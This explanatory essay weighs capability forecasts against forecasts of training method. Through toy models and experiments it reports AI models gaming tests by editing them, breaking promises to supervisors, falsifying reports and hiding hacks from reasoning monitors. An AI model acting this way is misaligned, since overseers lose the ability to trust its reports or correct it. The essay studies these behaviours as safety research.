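# Forecasting the technical route to advanced AI, and what safety planning needs from it

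## What do capability forecasts say, and what do they leave out?

A capability forecast predicts what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by a given date. It may give a score on a test, the length of a programming job that a model will finish unaided, or the year in which AI will match human researchers. It does not specify the technical route, which is the combination of training methods, data, architecture and use of computing power by which developers reach a capability. People who work on AI safety, including alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), rely on capability forecasts because protections take time to prepare. Predictions of the technical route are much rarer.

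### From a measure to a dated probability

A forecaster first chooses something to measure, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Benchmarks let researchers compare models released years apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes several in its account of a survey in which 421 people forecast the AI results of 2025. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and the score is the percentage a model resolves. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored on a scale where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is a level set by human experts. The survey's questions were the simplest kind of capability forecast. For example, the best FrontierMath score was 2% at first and rose to 24%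 with OpenAI's o3 model, and the median respondent expected it to reach 40% by the end of the year.

A single benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models as their scores near the maximum, so some forecasters use a composite index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But an index score means little to anyone who does not follow the field. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is appealing largely because it is measured in a unit most people understand, hours of human work.

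The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve for the chance of success, which falls as the human time rises:

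p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log H − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply the curve drops, and H, the model's 50% time horizon, is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. H measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on roughly a third and always failed on another third.

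In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days for models released since 2023, and every 89 days for those released since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, was published on November 20. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, according to the update, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

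If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is H₀ × 2^(t/d). Growing from 40 hours in November 2026 to 200 hours, or five working weeks, would take log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is a little over eight months, so the horizon would reach 200 hours around the start of August 2027. With the 196-day doubling time of the full record, it would do so in February 2028. The forecast therefore shifts by half a year depending on which stretch of history the forecaster thinks is the right guide, and the calculation can't settle that.

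The starting point is also uncertain. In its January task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimated times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In the example above, that would move the date by more than four months in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a separate concern, that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling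 time is a pattern in the data so far, and nobody has derived it from more basic principles.

The last step is to attach a probability. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra did this in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. As Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but recent progress looked faster, so Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. By March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66), and Cotra already thought the forecast much too conservative.

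### Who plans with these numbers

METR wants forecasts for its own risk assessments. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists among METR's aims better predictors of capabilities that could lead to loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. One such capability is AI research itself, because AI that speeds up AI development could compress years of progress into months. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, developers have already identified it as a capability to monitor and prepare for. Governments are also interested in forecasts. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks.

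AI companies also write capability levels into their safety policies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's 2023 preparedness framework sorted models into four levels of risk, from low to critical, in each of four areas. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, a model counted as "high" if, for instance, its help would enable anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create such a threat. The survey's median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise this area from medium to high during 2025. The criterion doesn't mention how the model was trained, and there seems to be no reason it should, since a model that can walk a biology student through making a weapon is dangerous however its developer trained it. Much of safety planning may therefore need only a forecast of which capability will arrive and when.

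The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the time horizon to date milestones such as the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group's description of the time horizon as "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". To date the milestone, the group also has to assume how long a horizon an automated coder needs. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo had cut this requirement from three years to one (at an 80% success rate), and the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear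 which horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does, and turned to other measures, including how much AI speeds up engineers.

In early November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The public cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will be able to build automated researchers that it would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers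 working without AI. They call for an industry-wide pause. Their date comes from extrapolation, but their case for a pause also rests on the claim that companies are not on track to align such a system, and capability trends cannot establish that.

Even as a description of capability, the headline number is incomplete. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review,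 attributes the unevenness to training with reinforcement learning, which has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show. This training method has therefore affected the scores that forecasters extrapolate.

### How developers build a frontier model

Training a current language model begins with pretraining. The model is a neural network, nearly always a descendant of the transformer, a 2017 design that passes its input through a stack of layers. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount of training text at 5 to 50 trillion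 tokens or more, from the web, books, code and documents. The pretrained model has learned a great deal, but it only continues the text it is given. In Lambert's example, such a model is given the opening words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", correctly supplies George W. Bush, and then goes on to the governor of Florida.

Supervised fine-tuning makes the model answer like an assistant. Developers collect examples of good responses and train the model to predict them token by token, much as in pretraining. Both stages are imitation learning, which trains a model to predict or copy examples.

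In reinforcement learning (RL) the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The first widely used form was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's ratings. People compare two answers to the same prompt x, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer y a score r(x, y) such that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. The language model then trains to maximize

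average r(x, y) − β × KL

where KL measures how far the model has moved from the version that fine-tuning produced, and β sets the price of moving. Without that second term, the model could drift towards odd answers that please the reward model and nobody else. Lambert notes that much of the feedback now comes from AI systems instead of people.

Outcome-based RL uses no reward model and rewards only the final result, regardless of the steps that led to it. For example, a program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, or runs tests on the code. Lambert calls this reward exact, unlike the learned approximation used in RLHF. The check is exact, but a model can still pass the tests without doing what the author of the task wanted. Automatic checks let developers do far more RL than human ratings allowed, and training recipes have shifted towards it, especially since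 the Chinese company DeepSeek popularized the approach with its R1 model in 2025. One openly documented run, for the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo 3.1, lasted about 28 days on 224 graphics processors, and scores were still rising when the developers had to stop. Researchers still dispute how much of a current model's ability comes from this stage and how much from pretraining.

Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by running more computation each time someone uses it. Scores rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation. One way to use more computation is to have the model write a long chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on its intermediate work, which people can also read.

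A model can also use recurrent depth, which means it runs the same layers several times before each output token. Engineers call such a model a looped transformer. It can do more computation per token without writing any extra text, and the intermediate results stay inside the network as numbers.

### Two systems with the same score

Two hypothetical systems each have a 50% time horizon of 40 hours and the same position on every composite index. System I's developer pretrained it on human text, then trained it to imitate experts using a huge set of recordings of long technical jobs, with every step and correction included. It used hardly any RL. System R's developer did less pretraining and used most of its computing power for outcome-based RL on millions of jobs that a program could grade. Both examples are exaggerated, since real developers mix these methods. A capability forecast made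 a few years earlier could have been equally accurate for either system.

We can't tell from the shared score what training rewarded. Training rewarded System I for doing whatever a skilled person would have done next, and System R for whatever passed the grader, which could include reward hacking, or scoring well by a means the task's designer did not intend. METR looks for reward hacking when it measures time horizons, and its reviewers re-score runs where they find it. This makes the horizon a fairer measure of ability, but a system that tried to cheat in a fifth of its runs could end up with the same horizon as one that never tried. Evidence of cheating has to come from other sources, such as the model's reasoning. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had another AI review that reasoning, and the review found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

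Such a review works only if people can read the system's reasoning, and a benchmark score based only on the finished work doesn't show whether they can, either. System I learned from records that people wrote, so its chain of thought would probably look like a colleague's notes. A reward for final results doesn't require System R to keep its chain of thought legible, or even to write much of one if its developer chose recurrent depth.

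The forecast also doesn't cover how the systems would behave outside their training tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most real work is messier. Given a vague instruction and no grader, System I might do what a typical expert would, including the expert's bad habits. System R might look for something that resembles a test and try to pass it. Or the two might behave the same way. These are guesses about hypothetical systems, and a 40-hour time horizon is compatible with all of them.

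Can alignment planners rely only on forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do and when, or do they also need route forecasts, which name the method or architecture specifically enough that the prediction could be wrong?

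## Why might two equally capable systems carry different risks?

System I and System R have the same score, but their developers trained them with different objectives. Many behaviours can satisfy the same objective, and some are more dangerous than others. The theoretical case for route forecasts is that the objective and the starting model both affect which behaviours a system ends up with.

### Prediction error and reward

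Imitation learning minimizes prediction error. Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives to response y after prompt x. Training makes the quantity

−average log π(y|x)

as small as possible, where the average runs over the recorded examples. It is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 2% of the recorded attempts at a task involve cheating, the best predictor gives cheating a probability of 2%, and a model that acts on its predictions will cheat about that often.

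RL maximizes

average r(x, y)

where r is the reward and the average runs over responses that the model itself produces. There is no recording to match, so a response that no person would have written counts as good if it scores well. Consider a simulated robot. If engineers train it to copy recordings of people walking, it will end up walking, perhaps badly. If they reward it for distance travelled, it may learn to walk, or it may learn to exploit a bug in the simulator that launches it across the landscape.

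The choice of reward matters more here than whether the method is called RL. If engineers rewarded the robot for staying close to the recordings, RL would have much the same effect as imitation. A reward for final results constrains behavior much less, because a pass or fail gives very little information about an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens.

Developers often include the β × KL penalty from the RLHF formula above. For a single prompt, the best possible result of that trade-off is

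π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the probability of response y in the starting model, r(y) is its reward, and π*(y) is its probability after ideal training. β is still the price of moving away from the starting model, and exp is the exponential function. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so to get probabilities we divide each value by the sum of them all. That sum cancels when we compare two responses, a and b:

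π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

RL multiplies the starting model's odds of response a over response b by a factor that depends on the difference in their rewards. If a earns one point more than b, the factor is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1, regardless of how a earned the extra point. A response with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

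### How a rare habit becomes the usual one

Suppose a model writes code and a program tests it. The model cheats on 2% of attempts, say by editing the tests. Cheating attempts always pass, and honest ones pass 10% of the time. The developer keeps only the passing attempts, retrains the model on them and repeats the process.

Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 are cheats, and all 20 pass. Of the 980 honest attempts, 98 pass. The developer retrains on the 118 attempts that passed, 17% of which are cheats. Cheating passes ten times as often as honest work, so the odds of cheating rise tenfold in every round.

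| Rounds of retraining | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 1 | 17% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 70% |
| 3 | 95% | 96% |

If the developer had trained a model to imitate all 1,000 original attempts, it would still cheat on 2% of them.

This filtering is a crude form of outcome-based RL, and it fits the formula if y stands for the choice between cheating and honest work. Cheating earns an average reward of 1 and honest work earns 0.1, so training multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(0.9/β), which is 10 when β is about 0.39. Each round starts from the model the last one produced, so three rounds have the same effect as a single round with a third of the penalty β. If cheating starts out rarer, it only takes more rounds to spread. A model that initially cheated once in a million attempts would reach even odds of cheating after six rounds, provided the developer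 sampled enough attempts to include the first few cheats.

Developers use procedures like this. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that carry the rewarded instances of a model into the next round and drop the others, sometimes with an automated scorer that checks only whether the task was completed. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL works partly by selecting among strategies already in the pretraining data, and that improving those strategies can be a secondary source of gains.

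The same arithmetic applies to traits that have nothing to do with cheating. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the general rule, which turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For any trait that a reader could score from the text of a response,

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how strongly a response shows the trait, ω is the factor by which training changed that response's probability, and Cov is their covariance. In the first round above, s is 1 for cheating and 0 for honest work, and ω is about 8.5 for cheating and 0.85 for honest work. The covariance is 0.15, which is the rise from 2% to 17%. But s could just as well measure flattery or overconfidence. If flattering answers happen to be correct more often, flattery will spread even though nobody rewarded it. Soubki and colleagues call this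 trait hitchhiking. When they built a toy model with a trait that was correlated with good answers but played no part in the reward, the trait spread, and when they reversed the correlation it declined.

### What the example leaves out

The biggest omission is that RL also makes models better at honest work. The model in the table has learned nothing about programming, and its score would fall sharply if reviewers counted its cheats as failures, as METR's reviewers do. So it isn't yet an example of equal capability.

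Suppose instead that honest work passes 10% of the time in the first round, 40% in the second and 80% in the third. Cheating now rises to 17%, 34% and 39%. On a test that left no way to cheat, this model would pass about 80% of the time. A model that had reached the same skill by imitation, and cheated on 2% of attempts, would also pass about 80% of the time. These two models are much closer to Systems R and I, because they are equally capable but one cheats about twenty times as often when it can.

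The example also assumes a grader that never catches cheating. If it caught 95% of cheats, cheating would pass half as often as honest work in the first round, and its share would fall to 1%. The risk from outcome-based RL therefore depends heavily on how good the grader is, which a route forecast of just "lots of RL" leaves out.

A model's starting point matters more than the table suggests. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* gives a model three options: fail, do the task faithfully (which works 80% of the time) or hack it (which always works). Each training step pushes an option up or down in proportion to its current probability multiplied by how far its reward is above or below average. If a model starts out failing on 90% of attempts, working faithfully on 9% and hacking on 1%, faithful work gets about seven times as strong a push as hacking, despite its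 lower reward, because the model tries it more often. Such a model can learn to do the task faithfully first, but with enough further training it still moves to hacking, which earns more reward. When each step uses only a small sample of attempts, runs from the same starting point can also end up in different places, because a hack that happens to be sampled early makes later hacks more likely.

Geodesic also considers two motives that produce identical behaviour in training, such as wanting to help the user and wanting a high score. The reward can't separate them, so whichever is more common at the start tends to take over, and the difference shows only in situations that training didn't cover. In that case the earlier, imitative stages of training would decide which motive RL strengthens. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, also distinguishes actions from motivations, and urges humility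 about predicting how training affects motivations.

Reward-seeking, meaning acting on what the model believes the grader rewards, is the motive that worries researchers most, and Cotra argued in 2022 that training on human approval could produce it. But a high reward doesn't prove that a model seeks reward. *Physics of RL* points out that a model could in principle memorize a good action for every training task and have no concept of reward at all. In that post's toy model, both reward-seeking and task-specific habits improve with practice, and either could reach a perfect score. Reward-seeking comes to dominate if it starts out more successful or improves faster. More varied training favours it, assuming that working out what a grader wants helps in every task while a habit learned in one task helps mostly in that task. A reader of the post replied that arithmetic also helps in many tasks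 without being reward-seeking, so varied training could strengthen general competence just as much.

These are toy models with assumed numbers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring the pressures in real training runs. The evidence so far is mixed. Apollo Research reports that RL can increase reward-seeking over a run, but vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) failed to reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

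### Brandes's case for pure language modelling

In *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (2023), Nadav Brandes argued that developers could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) more safely by training models to predict text than by using open-ended RL. Brandes doesn't object to RLHF, as long as it makes a model more helpful without adding much capability.

Part of the argument is that prediction puts little pressure on a model to exceed human level. A model that learns chess by predicting human moves ends up weaker than AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. Nothing in AlphaZero's training depended on how well humans play. A language model might surpass people in speed and breadth of knowledge, but prediction wouldn't train it to learn a fact that no human has ever known and that has no bearing on how humans think.

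Brandes also expected the reasoning to be readable. Developers could get more out of a model by chaining many short steps, each written in plain language. A second model or a person could then check the chain for suspicious plans or gaps in logic. To hide a plot, the model would have to fit it inside a single step or write innocent-looking text that its later steps would decode and follow.

Brandes compares a model that only gives satisfactory answers with one that can also leave itself coded instructions for a plan no human would understand. Next-token prediction does not favour the second model, but rewarding the final result might, because planning ahead helps with hard problems.

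After OpenAI announced o1 and o3 in late 2024, Brandes returned to the subject in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*. The post argues that when RL is at the core of training, models learn to plan, their written reasoning may no longer reflect how they reach answers, and their capabilities no longer naturally level off around human level.

In the 2023 post, Brandes also saw a good chance that chaining existing models would advance faster than building better ones, since anyone could try chaining and few companies could afford to train a leading model. Brandes even suggested that models of about GPT-4's level might be enough for systems close to human level. The forecast was wrong, and in the later post Brandes concedes having perhaps been too optimistic about how much economic effort would go into better systems without better underlying models. The error doesn't refute the safety argument,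 which is about what would happen if developers stuck to prediction. In a comment on the original post, Brandes wrote that, given that language models exist, the safest path might be to stay with pure ones. Developers did not take that path, so planners can't count on the protections Brandes expected from it.

The claim about planning seems the weakest of the three. As a later reviewer of the 2023 post observed, people soon built agents around language models, so a system could pursue goals even if prediction alone never gave it any. Human text also contains many plans and lies, and an accurate predictor will learn to produce both.

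### Could imitation do the same job?

Even if imitation is safer, it may not be able to match RL. Critics of avoiding RL argue that a developer who gives it up will need a much smarter underlying model to do the same amount of useful work. If danger grows mainly with how smart the underlying model is, avoiding RL could increase the risk. These critics would rather cut particular kinds of RL, such as training that rewards a model for outwitting its grader or for using strategies people can't understand, and keep the kinds that bring out abilities the model already has.

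There may also be a limit to what a system can learn by imitation. In one online debate, a sceptic imagined researchers training AlphaZero only up to a chess rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and recording every stage of its improvement. They then train a second model to imitate that record. The sceptic was sure that the second model could not, without further training, extrapolate the improvement to a rating of 3500, far beyond any human, and thought the same limit applied to imitating the way scientists make discoveries over months and years. The other side thought a future imitation learner could reach 3500 if it also had access to a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero.

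If the sceptic is right, developers will add some other way to learn, and the safety argument for imitation will no longer cover the whole system. In the sceptic's example, a Pac-Man player learns by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind if it goes on learning with the game score as its reward. *Foom & Doom 2* goes further. It predicts that a form of AI not yet invented will rely on RL throughout, and argues that, for alignment purposes, this AI would be more like MuZero, another of DeepMind's game-playing systems, than like today's language models.

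Imitation can also pass on behaviour that RL produced. According to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, developers train nearly all current language models partly on synthetic data, and some of it probably consists of answers and reasoning from successful RL runs of earlier models. In the coding example, if a developer trained a new model purely by imitation on attempts from the model that had gone through three rounds, the new model would cheat about 95% of the time without having had any RL. A forecast of "mostly imitation" would be accurate but badly misleading unless the forecaster also specified whose behaviour the system imitates.

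### Does alignment come from the same training as capability?

The forecaster Thomas Larsen has hypothesized that a model's alignment will depend mostly on whichever part of its training was most responsible for its capabilities. If reinforcement learning on long technical tasks made a system capable, that training would also shape most of its goals, and a little alignment training would not change those goals much.

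Larsen argues that a developer could almost certainly train a very capable model, whatever its goals, to say that it is a nice chatbot and would never endanger humanity. The model would have learned to produce that sentence in that situation. But if the developer trained a model from scratch with a perfect reward, on tasks like those it would later do, Larsen would expect it to behave as intended, at least up to about human level. Similarly, making pupils write "I won't do X" a hundred times rarely changes them, but a Catholic home, school and church together often raise a child who stays Catholic. Larsen thinks current alignment training is closest to a single high-school ethics class.

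Larsen recognizes that the analogy mixes how much of the training concerns values with whether that training also produces the system's abilities. Larsen gives more weight to the second, because the habits that guide a system through a long project probably come from the training that taught it to complete long projects.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that capability can keep improving on rewards that damage alignment. A flawed training task still teaches ability, because a model needs intelligence and persistence to hack a good verification system, but the same flaw can teach the model the wrong goal.

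One reply is that developers may be able to separate abilities from motives. With careful alignment training before and after the main RL stage, a system might use the habits it learned in that stage to pursue better goals, and override those habits when they would cause harm. Training on narrow behaviour also sometimes changes a model's conduct much more broadly, which is hard to reconcile with Larsen's picture of a model that learns only to recite a sentence. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI are using RL itself to reward traits such as truthfulness and risk awareness, to see whether they carry over to new situations. If they do, what is rewarded would matter more than whether the method is RL.

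Another objection is that even a flawless grader of code would put no pressure on a model to care about human control of AI, because coding tasks don't put that control at stake. The model could be honest in every training task and still have no commitment that would restrain it in other situations.

The reply that most changes the hypothesis concerns similarity to deployment. Perhaps writing lines on a blackboard fails because it is nothing like the situation in which the pupil will be tempted. On this view, planners should ask which part of training most resembles the case they fear, such as an AI that runs a huge organization of its own copies and is ordered to do research as fast as possible. Pretraining on human text resembles that case least. RL on large technical projects may come closer, but those projects will be smaller than the feared case, and so, probably, will alignment exercises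 that tempt a model to do something unethical. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests adding decisions such as whether to evade human control or how to run the world if the opportunity arises. The post also warns that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

Larsen's hypothesis is also hard to apply until we know which training stage produced the capabilities. One commenter thought it was pretraining, because RL needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, and concluded that alignment training should start during pretraining. Larsen's emphasis on long projects suggests RL instead. Depending on which view they accept, safety researchers would focus on either the beginning or the end of training.

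### Is equal capability the right comparison?

The claim that method matters at a given level of capability suggests comparing equally capable systems, but Brandes rejects that comparison. The issue came up when a reader of the 2024 post argued that, at any given level of capability, a weaker text generator with more RL is safer than a stronger one without it.

The reader imagined two models learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The large model learns to answer immediately. The small one can't, so its developer rewards it for reaching the right answer after writing out the steps. Both end up equally accurate, but people can read the small model's steps. They can also alter those steps, and a drop in accuracy would show that the model uses them. The reader concluded that reinforcement learning could make a system easier to oversee by moving its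 reasoning into text.

Brandes answered that written reasoning doesn't require open-ended RL. The reader doubted that models trained only on web text would ever be very good at long chains of reasoning, and Brandes agreed that systems without this kind of RL would probably be much weaker. Brandes considered this an advantage, because the first priority is to stay below a dangerous level of capability, and only then to ask which method is safest at that level. The reader accepted that applying RL to a particular model probably makes it riskier. Much of their disagreement was therefore about which two systems to compare.

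The right comparison depends on the decision. A developer who has just finished pretraining and is considering a large RL run should compare the model before the run with the model after it. The run will make the model more capable, and the extra capability is part of the risk, so a comparison that held capability fixed would leave out one of the main reasons not to go ahead.

A safety planner who has accepted a capability forecast, such as a 200-hour time horizon by August 2027, still needs to know which protections would work on a system at that level, and whether the answer depends on how its developer built it. It makes sense to hold capability fixed for this question, but systems with equal scores may have underlying models of different strength. Without RL, System I might need a much stronger underlying model to match System R, and that model could have abilities the benchmark doesn't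 test, including reasoning without writing anything down. If imitation can't reach a 200-hour horizon at all, there will be no System I to compare, and the planner would need to know what the RL rewards, how easily a model can fool the grader, and whether people can still read the reasoning.

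## What do experiments show about training method and misbehaviour?

The obvious test would be to build Systems I and R, bring them to the same score and count how often each misbehaves. Researchers have mostly run cheaper experiments that compare early and late versions of one model or change one part of its training. The model's capability often changes at the same time.

### One training run at four stages

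A model that aims to help its users can write the same code as one that aims for a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about the grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, had an AI write thousands of fake memos, news articles and papers, then trained two copies of the same model on different sets of them. In the first copy's documents, the automatic grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, the grader favours loops and users prefer list comprehensions. None of the documents shows an AI acting on either preference, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

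Both copies then solve programming problems, and the researchers calculate

gap = R₁ − R₂

where R₁ is how often the first copy uses comprehensions and R₂ is how often the second does. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader against the users. The documents have to set two parties against each other, because in early trials with documents about only one party, models tended to infer that the others agreed with it.

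To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurement usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

The team then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capability-focused RL run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's advantage was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and small or doubtful on the other two.

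Preferring one style of Python is harmless, so the team repeated the experiment using honesty as the behaviour under test. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after reading the reverse. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

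Capability can't explain the 78-point gap itself, since the two copies started as the same model, but it could help explain why the gap grew. The late version was more capable as well as more heavily trained, and it might have absorbed the documents better, or recalled them more often because it reasoned for longer. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounted for the change, but they had no equally capable model with less RL to compare the late version with.

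This was also a single run. When vigji compared versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RL, the effect did not replicate, which suggests that it isn't universal. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model might only mean that the set-up was poor. They had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results.

They also measured two open models that the safety group Redwood Research had trained to cheat, using RL on coding tasks that a model could pass by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Although both models learned to cheat, only gpt-oss-120b became strongly attentive to the grader in general.

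### From cheating on code to other misbehaviour

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which learns to cheat on programming tasks can also start to misbehave in situations unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Their paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used real coding environments from Anthropic's training. The researchers told models about some ways to cheat, either in their instructions or through synthetic documents, and then applied reinforcement learning (RL). Models that adopted these methods then gave misaligned answers on unrelated tests. The documents alone did not have this effect, so the RL stage seemed to matter.

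Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. They gave the models programming-contest problems with three known loopholes, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests ran. They chose hard problems because the models then learned to hack more consistently.

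When the instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to use them under most settings. Their misalignment afterwards varied a great deal. In the version with synthetic documents, the most misaligned model was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, which gave misaligned responses 12.8% of the time on average over six tests. Nearly 11 of those percentage points came from one test, Frame Colleague, on which it misbehaved 65% of the time. The GPT-OSS models never learned to hack from documents alone. When the researchers combined the documents with the instructions, GPT-OSS-120B did learn to hack, but its misalignment score fell.

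The comparison model is the most useful part of the design because it went through the same RL with the loopholes closed. If RL itself caused the broader misbehaviour, both models should have shown it. But most of the models that could hack did worse on at least some tests, which suggests the flawed grader was the cause. The evidence is weaker for the 7-billion-parameter model, because its comparison model also drifted slightly towards misalignment. The comparison keeps the amount and type of training constant, but it doesn't guarantee equal capability. RL does little to teach programming to a model that can pass by exiting early, so the comparison model may well have become the better programmer.

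Golechha and colleagues also varied β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β at zero, Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model openly discussed its hacks. With β at 0.02, it still hacked but more often wrote reasoning that pretended to solve the problem properly. The penalty therefore made the model's reasoning look more honest, and the broader misalignment was also less severe. A developer who checked only the reasoning or only the broader misalignment would misread the run.

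### A penalty on the wrong text

Google found a related effect by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

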